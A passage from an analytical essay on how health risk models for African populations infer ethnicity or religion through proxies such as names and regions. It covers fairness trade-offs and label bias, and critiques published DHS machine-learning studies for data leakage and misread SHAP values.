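The studies of presidents are least informative about groups that have never had a president. Franck and Rainer put all such groups in each country into one category, which included groups as different as remote herders and traders in the capital. Many of the small groups with the highest recorded child death rates probably belong to this category, and a change of leader from one large group to another cannot show why those rates are so high.

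## What a model learns when ethnicity or religion is included, removed or inferable

Developers who worry that a model will base its predictions on ethnicity often start by deleting the ethnicity column, which computer scientists call blindness. Tschantz (2022) explains in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* that few researchers favour this approach because a model can effectively recreate the missing column from the others. How much of the difference between groups remains in the predictions depends on how well the other columns predict ethnicity.

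### Scores without the group

Given enough data, a model that has no record of a person's group produces a score close to

E[*Y* | *x*] = Σ P(*g* | *x*) × E[*Y* | *x*, *g*], summed over every group *g*.

*Y* is the outcome, here 1 if a child dies before age five and 0 if the child survives. *x* is the set of features the model has, such as surname, village and the mother's schooling. P(*g* | *x*) is the share of people with those features who belong to group *g*, and E[*Y* | *x*, *g*] is the death rate among people in that group with those features. The score is an average of the groups' death rates, weighted by how likely the child is to belong to each group. Training produces this sum without developers programming it, because the average outcome among people with the same features is the prediction with the smallest squared error.

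Take two groups of equal size that lose 67 and 144 of every 1,000 children, the lowest and highest rates among the four ethnic categories in Nigeria's 2016 survey. The model has a single feature, a type of surname. It points to the right group for 90% of the people in each, and within a group it has no connection with mortality. The two possible scores are

0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × 144 = 74.7 and 0.1 × 67 + 0.9 × 144 = 136.3.

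In the lower-risk group, nine tenths of people get a score of 74.7 and one tenth get 136.3, so the average is 80.9. The proportions are reversed in the higher-risk group, where the average is 130.1. The gap between the average scores is 49.3 deaths per 1,000, so 64% of the original gap of 77 remains after the developers delete the group variable.

The figure is 64% because surnames that indicate the wrong group shrink the gap twice. First, a tenth of the people behind each surname group's score belong to the other group, so the two scores differ by only 61.6, or 80% of the true gap. Then a tenth of each group gets the other group's score, which removes a fifth of the remaining gap. When the groups are equal in size and the feature is right with probability *a* in both, the share of the gap that remains is (2*a* − 1)².

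| Surname points to the right group | Lower score | Higher score | Share of the gap that remains | Higher-risk group given the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 97.8 | 113.2 | 4% | 40% |
| 75% | 86.3 | 124.8 | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 74.7 | 136.3 | 64% | 10% |
| 99% | 67.8 | 143.2 | 96% | 1% |

A weak proxy therefore brings back very little. With the 90% surname, a tenth of the children in the higher-risk group get a score of 74.7, about half their real risk of 144. This error is visible in the last column but not in the averages. These children are unlikely to be a random sample of the group. They may have a father from the other group, or a family that changed its name when it moved to town.

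Suppose a programme can visit 1,000 of 2,000 children, who are split equally between the two groups, and 211 of the 2,000 would die. If the model is given each child's group, the programme visits the whole higher-risk group and reaches 144 of the 211. If the model is given only the surname, the programme reaches 136. If it chose children at random, it would reach about 106. With the surname instead of the group, the programme reaches only about eight fewer of the children who would die, but it reaches 14 fewer in the higher-risk group and about seven more in the other.

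Real models also include features such as schooling and wealth, which change the second part of the formula. The proxy matters only for the part of the gap that these features don't explain.

### How well names and places reveal a group

Harris (2015), in *What's in a Name?*, estimated the ethnic makeup of a list of Kenyan names without classifying anyone on it. Harris first measured how common each name is in each group, using areas where nearly everyone belongs to one group. Each name on a new list then gives an equation. For example, suppose a list contains only two groups, and 4% of the first group and 1% of the second have a certain name. If 1.6% of the people on the list have that name, the first group must make up 20% of the list. With thousands of names, a computer finds the group shares that best fit all the equations.

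Simulations compared this method with the usual approach, which assigns each person to a group and adds up the results, using Kenyan names and lists of 32,000 people. In five of six invented populations, this method's errors were 8% to 12% as large as those of the usual approach. The usual approach did better in the sixth, which had exactly the ethnic mix that this approach assumed.

The usual approach depends on the mix because of Bayes' rule, which gives the weights in the formula:

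P(*g* | name) = P(name | *g*) × P(*g*) ÷ P(name).

If a name is nine times as common in one group as in the other, and the two groups are equally large, a person with that name has a 90% probability of belonging to the first group. If the first group is a tenth of the population, the probability is only 50%. A developer who tests how well a surname predicts group membership in one district therefore learns little about how well it does so in another.

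Harris applied the method to voter registers from the 138 polling stations of Kuresoi, in Kenya's Rift Valley, before and after the violence that followed the 2007 election. At most stations where the ethnic makeup changed, the Kalenjin share had risen and either the Kikuyu or the Kisii share had fallen. This fits testimony that attackers drove out Kikuyu and Kisii residents, though Harris cautions that ordinary migration and deaths also contributed. Nobody had recorded these voters' ethnicity, so Harris could not check the estimates directly.

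In *Diversity and Liberalisation Reforms*, Simson and Harris used names to classify about 145,000 individuals with bachelor's degrees from the University of Nairobi into nine categories. The method's average estimated probability that a graduate belonged to the assigned category was 0.94, but the share of graduates it classified correctly is unknown.

Their categories also show that a name can indicate a person's religion but not their ethnicity. Some Kenyan Muslims have a Muslim first name and an ethnic surname, and the method usually classifies them by surname. Others have only Arabic or Quranic names, so Simson and Harris put them in a single "Muslim" category that probably includes Somali, Digo and Swahili graduates. Harris had encountered the same problem in the north-east, where groups with quite different histories share Islamic names. A model with names but no ethnicity column could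 therefore learn from one Muslim group's high mortality to predict higher mortality for Muslims in general.

First names also carry information about poverty. Simson and Harris scored each name by the poverty rate of the places where voters with that name live, and treated unusual spellings such as Antonate and Collince as signs of less schooling in the family. So a developer cannot assume that a name affects a model's predictions only through ethnicity, because it may also separate richer families from poorer ones within the same group.

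Where people live indicates their ethnicity in a different way from their names. In the survey that Victora and colleagues used, over 95% of Kenya's Kalenjin women lived in the Rift Valley. If Kalenjin women made up 12% of all women in Kenya, and a quarter of all women lived in that region, about 46% of women there would be Kalenjin, compared with fewer than 1% elsewhere.

Combining a woman's name with where she lives reveals far more about her ethnicity. If names and places are unrelated within each group, a name nine times as common among the Kalenjin as among others would raise the probability that a woman in the Rift Valley is Kalenjin from 46% to 88%. For a woman in Nairobi, the same name would raise it only to about 7%. A Kalenjin woman who had moved to Nairobi would therefore get a score based almost entirely on other ethnic groups. Tschantz gives a similar example: the language a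 family speaks at home is a much better clue to whether they are immigrants once one knows which country they live in. Checking columns one at a time will miss such combinations.

Language models can now infer ethnicity from names without the list of names from known groups that earlier methods needed. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, gave 35 models people's names and places of residence and asked for each person's group. In a Florida sample with equal numbers of white, black, Hispanic and Asian voters, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly classified 83.8%. Its accuracy was 82.8% without the county and 69.7% with only the surname. Deleting surnames but keeping first names would therefore not fully prevent a model from inferring ethnicity.

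Newer models are not reliably better at classifying names, and longer reasoning made some of them much worse. Small models can also learn the task. After one that runs on an ordinary computer was trained on about 1,200 names that Gemini had labelled, its score in Florida rose from 7.3% to 75.7%.

The study could not check Gemini's classifications of individuals in any African country. The nearest comparison is Lebanon, where the voter file lists each person's religious sect. In equal samples from seven sects, Gemini classified 66.5% of voters correctly, compared with 14% expected from guessing. It recognised 97.2% of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34.2% of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. Under the formula, when developers delete the group column, the model's prediction for a group with distinctive names still mostly reflects that group's own death rate.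 For a group whose names are shared with other groups, the model predicts those groups' rate instead. If a group with shared names has high mortality, the model will understate it for most of the group's children.

For Uganda, Dasanaike could compare only the models' totals with the census. The next table gives percentages of the population. The last two rows are sums and remainders calculated from the published figures.

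| Ethnic group | Census | Gemini 3.0 Flash | GPT-4o | GLM-5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baganda | 16.5 | 24.7 | 19.8 | 31.9 |
| Banyankole | 9.6 | 17.1 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Basoga | 8.8 | 10.5 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Next seven groups together | 32.8 | 35.5 | 27.0 | 26.6 |
| All smaller groups | 32.3 | 12.2 | 33.8 | 14.5 |

Dasanaike notes that the models tend to overestimate the three largest groups, probably because they assign ambiguous names to those groups. Smaller groups seem to be undercounted as a result. Groups outside the ten largest make up about a third of the population in the census but only an eighth in Gemini's results. Some of the difference may be real, since the voter roll leaves out children, but GPT-4o's total for the smaller groups is close to the census.

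Dasanaike's earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), describes the Ugandan estimates as within 3.3 percentage points for all ten groups. That is true only if one picks the best of several models separately for each group. Gemini's estimate for the Baganda was off by 8.2 points. Dasanaike also acknowledges in this version that totals cannot show how accurate the models are for individuals. If 100 of 1,000 voters are Acholi, and a model labels 100 people Acholi but gets only 50 of them right, the total is exact even though the model has missed half of the Acholi.

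Wrong guesses also shrink the measured gaps between groups. An analyst who sorted the children in the worked example by surname would find death rates of 74.7 and 136.3, a gap only 80% as large as the true one. Allowing for uncertainty in the guesses may not help much. In American data, Dasanaike used a classifier's probabilities to calculate intervals for 18 gaps between racial groups, and only five of the intervals contained the true gap.

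### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

When proxies are left in a model, children with the same score have different risks depending on their group, which most people would not expect of a fair score. Among children who score 74.7 in the worked example, 74.7 per 1,000 die, so the model is calibrated for the population as a whole. But the rate is 67 per 1,000 in the lower-risk group and 144 per 1,000 in the other. A developer who checked calibration only on the whole test set would miss this difference.

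Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, define three conditions that such a score might meet. Calibration within groups requires that, among people in each group with a given score, the outcome occurs at the rate the score indicates. Balance for the positive class requires that people who turn out to have the outcome, here the children who die, have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who don't have it, here the survivors. The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from yes-or-no decisions to scores.

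| What the model has | Scores | Calibrated within groups | Average score in the lower- and higher-risk groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 67, 144 | Yes | 67 and 144 |
| The 90% surname | 74.7, 136.3 | No | 80.9 and 130.1 |
| Neither | 105.5 for everyone | No | 105.5 and 105.5 |

In this example, children who die and children who survive have the same average score within each group, so comparing the two groups' average scores checks both balance conditions. A model that uses the group is calibrated but unbalanced, a model with no information is balanced but uncalibrated, and the model that uses the surname is neither calibrated nor balanced.

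No cleverer model can meet all three conditions here. If scores are calibrated within a group, the group's average score must equal its death rate, *p*. Write *D* for the average score of the children who die and *S* for that of the survivors. Then

*p* = *pD* + (1 − *p*)*S*, or, rearranged, *p*(1 − *D*) = (1 − *p*)*S*.

Balance requires *D* and *S* to be the same in both groups. Unless *D* is 1, dividing gives *S* ÷ (1 − *D*) = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). The right-hand side is 67 ÷ 933, or 0.072, for one group and 144 ÷ 856, or 0.168, for the other, so *D* and *S* cannot both be the same in the two groups. Balance is therefore possible only if the model predicts with certainty which children will die, because then *D* = 1 and *S* = 0, and both sides of the earlier equation are zero whatever the death rate.

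Kleinberg and colleagues first prove that if a set of scores meets all three conditions, then either perfect prediction is possible or the two groups have equal rates of the outcome. Their second theorem is that if scores nearly meet all three conditions, then either nearly perfect prediction is possible or the groups have nearly equal rates. As the violations of the conditions shrink to zero, so does the permitted distance from perfect prediction or equal rates. Both theorems apply to any way of producing the scores, including a committee of doctors.

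Better prediction reduces the conflict but does not end it. Suppose a calibrated model predicts much more accurately and gives the children who die an average score of 500 per 1,000 in both groups. Under the equation, survivors must then average 36 in the lower-risk group and 84 in the other.

The same thing happens when a programme turns scores into decisions. A programme might flag some children as high-risk, with one in five flagged children dying in each group and flagged children accounting for half of each group's deaths. Among 1,000 children in the lower-risk group, 67 die, so the programme must flag 167.5 children to include 33.5 of those deaths, and 134 of the flagged children survive. Among 1,000 in the higher-risk group, 144 die, so it must flag 360, of whom 288 survive. The programme therefore wrongly flags 14% of survivors in the first group and 34% in the second, even though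 flagged children have the same risk of death in both groups and the same share of deaths is missed.

The theorems came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that black defendants who were not arrested again had been labelled high-risk more often than white defendants who were not. Defenders answered that a given score meant the same risk for black and white defendants. Both were right, and Kleinberg and colleagues do not say which condition should be relaxed. In a health programme, the answer depends largely on what a flag does. If it brings help, it matters more that the programme does not miss children in danger. If it raises a premium, the 34% have a serious complaint. The conflict would disappear if clinics could make the two groups' death rates equal.

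Auditors cannot find these problems if they infer each child's group from the same surname that the model uses. They would compare children who scored 74.7 with children who scored 136.3, find each score exactly right, and miss the failure of calibration.

### Labels that record care instead of need

All of this assumes that the label is correct. Many health records contain only the illnesses of people who reached a clinic. In that case the model learns

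recorded illness = illness × the chance that an ill person's case gets into the records,

and it cannot separate the two factors.

In a hypothetical example, 20% of children in each of two equally sized groups are seriously ill. In one group 80% of the ill children reach a clinic, but in the other only 40% do because they live further away. The clinic records therefore show illness in 16% of children in the first group and 8% in the second. A model given each child's group would score the second group's need at half that of the first, although their needs are equal. Replacing group with a surname that identifies it correctly 90% of the time would still leave 64% of this false gap. Only a model with no information about group would give everyone the same score, 12%, which is below the true rate of 20% in both groups. Testing the model on records from the same clinics would not reveal the error.

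The standard example is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), a study from the United States. It examined a commercial system of a kind that health services used to choose patients for extra help. The system predicted the cost of each patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. But black patients had less access to care, so less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. At any given score, black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Removing this disparity would have raised the black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

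The clash between calibration and balance has no technical solution, but developers can change the label. For instance, they could predict signs of illness instead of spending, if those signs have been measured. Household surveys help because interviewers also visit families who never reach a clinic. Deaths in a birth history don't depend on a doctor's records, although some mothers may not report a child who died. Vaccination is a use of care, but it is the right label for an outreach programme looking for unvaccinated children. The risk of a misleading label is greater when developers train on clinic registers, insurance claims or answers to a question about recent diagnoses.

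Whether a model should include the group therefore depends on the label. Adding the group corrected the scores of children whose surnames had made their scores inaccurate when the label was death, but if the label were recorded illness, adding it would make the scores reflect the whole difference in access to care between groups.

### When using a proxy becomes discrimination

Nearly every feature in a health survey is related to ethnicity, so a definition of proxy discrimination that covered every such feature would be useless. Tschantz found that researchers use the term in several ways. Some require only that a feature can reveal the group. Others require that the model uses the feature, that the group ends up with different results, or that the use of the feature causes those results. The lawyers Prince and Schwarcz use a narrower definition, which covers a feature only if it is useful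 to the model because of its connection with the group.

Tschantz's best example is a genetic test for the sickle cell variant. Its result is associated with race and could serve as a proxy for it, but a doctor who uses the result to predict sickle cell disease is not indirectly guessing the patient's race. It would be odd to call this discrimination, however strong the association.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) also distinguishes between whether a feature can reveal a person's group and whether a model uses it that way, and bases the line between direct and indirect discrimination on this distinction. A developer can tell whether a simple model uses a feature by looking at the feature's weight. For more complex models, the paper proposes changing the feature and checking whether the predictions change. But if an auditor changes a woman's surname and not her village, a model that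 infers her group from the village will give the same score as before, and the test will miss the inference.

The formula at the start of this section provides another way to make this distinction, because a feature can change either P(*g* | *x*), the estimated probability that someone belongs to a group, or E[*Y* | *x*, *g*], the risk among members of the same group. The surname in the worked example affects the score only through the first term, while distance to a clinic might affect it only through the second. Suppose that, in both groups, 10% of children who live near a clinic and 30% of those who live far away are unvaccinated. If 20% of one group and 70% of the other live far away, the groups' average scores will be 14% and 24%. Adding each child's group to the model would not change any score, and the scores are calibrated within both groups.

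In practice most features predict risk by both routes. Kenyan first names, for example, can reflect both a family's ethnicity and its income. One remedy is to include the group when training the model and then, when scoring a person, replace P(*g* | *x*) with P(*g*), the group's share of the whole population. This removes the first route but keeps the second, so every score stays the same in the distance example and every child gets 105.5 in the surname example. The drawbacks are that the training data must record each person's group and that the developers knowingly understate the risk of children in the higher-risk group.

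An accurate prediction can still lead to discrimination. The prediction of 136.3 in the worked example is the correct average for the people who receive it. But if an insurer uses it to set premiums, members of the higher-risk group pay more because their names suggest which group they belong to, which is a clear case of proxy discrimination.

Distance is harder to classify. A remote group may lose nurses' visits because a model uses distance, even if the model never used it to infer anyone's ethnicity. Prince and Schwarcz's test would not count this as proxy discrimination. Lawyers might still call it indirect discrimination, and the families who lose their nurse have the same grievance either way. Software cannot decide such cases. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes algorithms that detect and remove the use of proxies in a model, but only after a person has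 judged which uses are inappropriate.

### Including the group or leaving it out

The best reason to include ethnicity or religion is that leaving it out harms high-risk children most. In the worked example, removing the group variable halved the scores of one in ten high-risk children, and the same score then corresponded to different risks in the two groups. The model still treated people by group, since 64% of the gap remained, but it did so less accurately, to the detriment of people whose names or addresses are unusual for their group.

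Victora and colleagues argue that wealth rankings are of little use for aiming help at particular communities, and that regional averages can hide poor people in rich cities. They recommend that health systems routinely record ethnicity to guide help and check whether it works. Their proposal concerns groups, however, and a health system can send a vaccination team to a neglected community without scoring each mother.

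However, an ethnic label usually stands in for something a programme could measure. Where distance to a clinic is the cause, recording it gives a more accurate score for every family, including those from other groups who live just as far away. The label also goes out of date, as it did for the Djerma of Niger. The gain from including it can be modest. When the data already contained a good proxy, adding the label meant identifying about eight more of the 211 children who would die. A programme might gain as much by adding one more useful question to the survey.

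Recording people's ethnic or religious group is also dangerous. Kuresoi's voter registers did not record ethnicity, but Harris could trace who had disappeared from them by names alone. Harris observes that violent targeting is easier where ethnic groups live apart, as they do there. If a health database listed each family's group beside its address, an attacker would not have to guess. This argument is somewhat weaker now that a language model can guess the group for a few cents, but those guesses are often wrong, especially for small groups, while the database would be correct.

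Including ethnicity or religion seems most justified when the label is a true measure of need, the score is used only to offer help, and nobody has measured the causes directly. An outreach programme that looks for unvaccinated children may meet all three conditions. An insurer meets none of them, and neither does a hospital that predicts need from past attendance and uses the score to ration care. For those uses, leaving ethnicity and religion out is better than including them, but it will not be enough while a model can infer them from names, villages and languages in the data.

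A programme can also leave ethnicity or religion out of the score but still record it for a sample of families, under separate control, so that auditors can compare errors between groups, as researchers have done in Togo. A few thousand records would be enough to compare the larger groups. For small groups like those that nearly vanished from Gemini's Ugandan totals, the auditors would have to seek out extra families.

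## Predictive models trained on African health data

DHS files are free, and ordinary software can train a model on them in minutes, so papers predicting illness or missed care from these surveys have become common. In most of them, researchers choose an outcome, train between five and sixteen types of model, keep the one that scores best, rank its features by importance, and use the ranking to advise health ministries. Region and religion are often among the features. Few researchers check whether the model makes more mistakes for some groups than for others.

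Three recent studies use Ethiopian surveys. *Modeling predictors of incomplete antenatal care utilization among reproductive-age women in Ethiopia* (Adem, Alhur and colleagues, 2026) predicts which women will make fewer than four antenatal visits. *Interpretable prediction of neonatal mortality and its key predictors using machine learning* (Bitew, Assabie and Tegegne, 2026) predicts deaths in the first month of life, and *Machine learning-based prediction of fever among under-five children in Ethiopia* (Warssamo, 2026) predicts fever. Two more studies use Nigeria's 2018 DHS. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Institutional Delivery Dropout (IDD) Among Nigerian Women* (Sani, Alhur and Ahmed, 2026) predicts which women who had antenatal care will give birth outside a health facility, and *Predicting Childhood Anaemia in Nigeria* (Ja'afar and Uthman, 2025) predicts which children have anaemia.

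*Predicting Measles Vaccination Defaulting in Uganda and Kenya* (Nantongo, Nabukenya and Nabende, 2026) predicted which infants would miss their first measles vaccine. *Application of machine learning algorithms to predict early childhood development in children* (Tebeje, Tesfaye and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether children in Kenya, Mozambique and Tanzania were reaching the milestones for their age. In the table, the figure in brackets is the accuracy of predicting the more common outcome for everyone.

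| Study | Data | Predicted outcome | Group features available | Accuracy | Rank of group or place | Errors reported by ethnic group or religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adem and colleagues | Ethiopia 2019, 3,979 women | Fewer than four antenatal visits | Region, religion | 67% (58%) | Somali region 5th, Tigray 8th | No |
| Warssamo | Ethiopia 2016, 8,592 children | Fever in the past two weeks | Region, religion | 92% (86%) | Region 2nd, religion joint 8th | No |
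| Bitew and colleagues | Ethiopia 2000–2019, 40,680 births | Death in the first month | Region, religion | 90% (67%) | Neither in top ten | No |
| Sani and colleagues | Nigeria 2018, about 16,100 women | Birth outside a facility after antenatal care | Religion, region | 74% (52%) | Religion in top three | No |
| Ja'afar and Uthman | Nigeria 2018, 13,136 children | Anaemia | Ethnicity, religion, region | 76% (68%) | None in top ten | By ethnic group |
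| Nantongo and colleagues, Kenya | 2022, 6,403 infants | No measles vaccine | County; ethnicity dropped | 84% (74%) | Previous district 5th, county 6th | No |
| Nantongo and colleagues, Uganda | 2016, 6,793 infants | No measles vaccine | District; ethnicity dropped | 84% (78%) | District 5th | No |
| Tebeje and colleagues | Three countries 2022–23, 12,860 children | Development on track | None | 66% (57%) | – | No |

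The accuracy figure for Adem and colleagues comes from their published counts, and the figure for Bitew and colleagues comes from their published error rates in a sample with two survivors for every death. Several of the models are little more accurate than a crude guess. In the three-country study, 78% of Kenyan children were on track, compared with 39% in Mozambique and 47% in Tanzania. Guessing "on track" for every Kenyan child and "not on track" for the rest would have been right about 64% of the time.

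### An Ethiopian model of antenatal care

Of the 8,885 women interviewed for Ethiopia's 2019 Mini-DHS, Adem and colleagues studied the 3,979 who had given birth in the previous five years. Of these, 1,656 had made fewer than four antenatal visits, the study's definition of incomplete care. The features cover each woman's age, schooling, religion, family, household wealth and region. They do not include her ethnic group, her distance from a clinic or whether the clinic had any staff.

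The researchers turned every answer into yes-or-no columns, including eleven for region, and set aside a fifth of the women for testing. Their best model was a random forest, which combines the results of 250 decision trees into one score. Each tree is trained on a different random part of the data and sorts women with a series of questions, such as whether a woman lives in a town and whether she went to secondary school.

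Among the 796 test women, the model correctly identified 197 of the 331 with incomplete care and wrongly flagged 127 of the 465 with complete care, for an accuracy of 67%. The paper reports 68.8%, apparently because it divides by 778 women instead of 796. It also reports a recall of 72.7%, but this is the share of women with complete care whom the model correctly identified. For women with incomplete care, whom an outreach programme would want to find, the share was 60%.

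The four most important features were being in the richest category, secondary schooling, living in a town and primary schooling. Living in the Somali region ranked fifth, Benishangul-Gumuz seventh, Tigray eighth and Harari tenth. Living in the Somali or Harari region raised a woman's predicted risk, while living in Tigray or Benishangul-Gumuz lowered it. The abstract lists Tigray among the "top predictors of incomplete ANC utilization" without giving the direction, so a reader could easily think that women there are more likely to miss care.

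In Ethiopian data, a person's region can come close to identifying their ethnicity. The 1995 constitution created a federation whose regions mostly follow ethnic and linguistic boundaries, and several are named after an ethnic group. In the 2007 census, about 97% of people in the Somali region were Somali and nearly 97% of people in Tigray were Tigrayan. Almost everyone in the Somali region is Muslim, and almost everyone in Tigray is Orthodox Christian. A model that lowers the scores of women in Tigray and raises those of women in the Somali region therefore treats two ethnic groups differently, even though it has no data on ethnicity. The match is much weaker in some other regions. Only about 9% of people in the Harari region were Harari, and no group made up much more than a quarter of the population of Benishangul-Gumuz.

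Adem and colleagues suggest plausible explanations for the high risk in the Somali region. Many families there move with their herds, while clinics are fixed and often lack staff and supplies. Some women also avoid clinics where a man would attend them. The model had no data on these factors, so the region's name stood in for all of them.

The Tigray result shows how quickly such a stand-in can go out of date. Interviewers collected the data between March and June 2019. A two-year war began in Tigray in November 2020 and wrecked much of the region's health system. A programme that used this model today would still lower the scores of women in Tigray and send fewer nurses there. The paper, published in July 2026, states that the survey may not describe current conditions but does not mention the war.

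### What a SHAP value measures

Most of these studies rank features by their SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction for one person among its features. SHAP values are based on Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose a model predicts a 42% risk for the average woman and 75% for a woman who lives in the Somali region and never went to school. It would predict 70% given only her region and 50% given only her schooling. The contribution of each fact depends on which one is added first.

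| Order | Added by region | Added by schooling |
|---|---|---|
| Region first | 70 − 42 = 28 | 75 − 70 = 5 |
| Schooling first | 75 − 50 = 25 | 50 − 42 = 8 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 26.5 | 6.5 |

The two averages add up to 33 points, exactly the difference between this woman's score and the average. With more features, the same rule applies to every possible order:

SHAP value of a feature = average over all orders of (prediction just after the feature becomes known − prediction just before).

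With 30 features, there are far too many orders to try, so the software uses shortcuts. To rank features for a whole population, researchers average the sizes of the values over everyone, ignoring their signs.

The 26.5 points describe how the model calculates, and would be the same whether the region's name stood for distance, poverty, custom or a shortage of midwives. If the survey had recorded distance to a clinic, SHAP would probably have assigned some of those points to distance instead, even though nothing about the woman's life would have changed. Bitew and colleagues warn that SHAP values can reflect confounding or proxies and do not identify causes.

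A feature's rank also depends on how many people it applies to. Take a simple model in which living in a certain region adds *b* to the score, and a share *q* of the sample lives there. Each woman in the region has a SHAP value of *b*(1 − *q*) and each woman elsewhere has −*bq*, so the average size is

*q* × *b*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*) × *bq* = 2*bq*(1 − *q*).

Women from the Somali region make up 8.6% of the Ethiopian sample, and women in the richest category 38.2%. If both features changed an individual's score by the same amount, wealth would look three times as important. A model can therefore penalize a small ethnic group heavily even when that group's feature ranks low in importance.

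Harari, by contrast, supplied 7.7% of the women in the sample, because the survey's designers wanted enough interviews in every region, but had only about 0.25% of Ethiopia's population in the 2007 census. In a sample that matched the population, its importance under the formula would be almost 30 times smaller, and it would surely not be in the top ten. Splitting a variable into columns also affects the rankings. Warssamo ranks region as a single feature and Adem and colleagues rank each region separately, so second place in one study and fifth in the other are not comparable.

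An explanation of a model's prediction can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Adem and colleagues explain the scores of two women. For the second, they write that her lack of schooling reduced her risk of incomplete care, while belonging to the richest category and living in Benishangul-Gumuz increased it. All three claims contradict their findings for the whole sample, so they probably swapped the two colours on the chart. A nurse who relied on that explanation would draw the wrong conclusion about all three features.

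### From rankings to recommendations

Some advice depends only on an accurate prediction. For example, Nantongo and colleagues recommend vaccination outreach in the Ugandan districts where many infants miss the measles vaccine, which is sensible whatever the reason they miss it, provided the prediction is right. Advice to change a feature, however, works only if the feature causes the outcome.

Warssamo's study of fever recommends strategies to "address the influence of religion", after religion tied with anaemia for eighth place among the predictors. Readers cannot tell which religion's children had more fever, because the average size of SHAP values doesn't show the direction of an effect and the study's table of fever rates by family characteristics omits religion. The paper also treats the average for diarrhoea, 19.3, as a shift in log-odds that makes fever nearly certain, but 44.5% of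 the children with recent diarrhoea in the data had a fever.

Tebeje and colleagues recommend limiting mothers' screen time because they read their SHAP chart as showing that children of mothers without media exposure did better. Their descriptive figures point the other way. Among children whose mothers listened to the radio, watched television or read newspapers, 68% were developing on track, compared with 44% of other children. An adjusted effect can differ from a raw one, but such a large reversal needs an explanation. The paper's measure also cannot separate television from newspapers.

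*Spatial analysis of under-five children mortality and associated determinants in Ghana* (Iddrisu, Adzesi and Siddiq, 2026) uses a gradient boosting model with nine features, trained on only 16 rows of data, one for each region of Ghana. It calls antenatal care the "most influential determinant" of child deaths and credits it with over 75% of the variation between regions. With so few rows, a flexible model can find a pattern by chance, so this ranking may be mostly noise. Regions with more antenatal care may also have better roads and hospitals, which could also affect child deaths. The paper describes this model as exploratory and relies mainly on a different one to map the risk, but its policy advice still gives priority to antenatal care.

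The name of an outcome can also imply a cause. Sani and colleagues call giving birth outside a facility "dropout" and describe it as a woman's decision. Nearly half of the women in their sample had given birth outside a facility, including 76% of those with no schooling and 12% of those with higher education. The survey did not record whether the nearest facility had staff or was open at night. The model's features also include religion but not ethnicity, so any difference between Hausa and Igbo women that schooling, wealth and region do not capture can appear as an effect of religion. A health official who reads that religion is one of the three strongest predictors of dropout might speak to imams even where the problem is a lack of midwives.

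*Prediction of incomplete immunization among under-five children in East Africa* likewise describes SHAP as finding the factors that "lead to" incomplete vaccination. The model's top features are family size, antenatal care, the mother's age, the place of birth, birth order and birth spacing. Even Bitew and colleagues, who repeatedly warn against causal readings, write in their abstract that antenatal visits and early breastfeeding "affected survival outcomes".

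### Invented records and flattering scores

Most of these outcomes are lopsided. If 14% of children have a fever, a model can be right 86% of the time by never predicting one. Researchers therefore often balance the data with a method called SMOTE, which invents extra records of the rarer outcome. It takes a real person, *x*, finds a similar person with the same outcome, *x*′, and creates a record somewhere between them:

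new record = *x* + λ(*x*′ − *x*), where λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

Balancing a dataset with invented records is safe if those records stay in the training data. If researchers balance the data before splitting it, the test data will contain near-copies of training records, and the model will score far better than it would on new people. Yes-or-no columns make the problem worse. When ordinary SMOTE combines the records of a woman from the Somali region and a woman from Afar, the new record may be 0.4 Somali and 0.6 Afar. No real woman has fractions in those columns, so a model can learn that fractions always mean incomplete care. Bitew and colleagues and Nantongo and colleagues used a version of SMOTE that avoids these fractions.

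Adem and colleagues write that they balanced their data after the split, but they report adding 667 invented records of women, exactly the number needed to balance the whole sample. The training data alone would have needed about 534. Their test women have the natural mix of outcomes, so the 67% accuracy is probably close to the truth. The paper's headline figures, 73% accuracy and an AUC of 79%, are less reliable. They come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of the training data as a practice test. (The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen woman with incomplete care higher than a randomly chosen woman with complete care.) Balancing raised the random forest's AUC in the practice tests from 68% to 79% but left it at 70% on the test women, which suggests that the practice tests contained invented records. Further tuning raised the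 AUC on the test women to 74%.

Balancing also distorts the scores. The Ethiopian model starts from a 50% risk of incomplete care for every woman because that was the share in its balanced data, but the actual share was 42%. A programme that treated the scores as actual probabilities would overestimate the need for outreach.

The fever study has a more serious problem, because its scores seem to come from balanced data, although Warssamo reports balancing only the training data. For all five models, the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity are consistent with one another only if about 50.7% of the scored children were in the class the paper treats as positive. That was the share of children without fever in the balanced training data, compared with 86% in the survey. The 98.7% sensitivity also seems to be the share of children without fever whom the model classified correctly.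 For children with fever the figure would be 85.6%, and most of those cases were synthetic, since balancing increased the fever cases in the training data from about 840 to 5,028. These figures therefore don't show how well the model would detect fever in real children.

In the study of newborn deaths, the researchers kept only two survivors for every death before splitting the data into training and test sets. A third of the babies in the test data had therefore died, compared with about 4% in the surveys. The model's precision, the share of flagged babies who had died, was 83% on the test data. With the same error rates and the surveys' actual death rate, it would fall to about 32%.

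Some of that model's features also revealed the outcome it was meant to predict. Two of the most important were the number of children a woman had ever had and the number still living, and the difference between them shows whether any child has died. If a woman has no living children, the child in her record must have died. The top-ranked feature, how soon the mother began breastfeeding, has a similar flaw, because a baby who dies within an hour of birth may never be fed. Bitew and colleagues acknowledge that the number of living children may partly reflect earlier deaths, but they kept it in the model. Region and religion might have ranked higher without these features.

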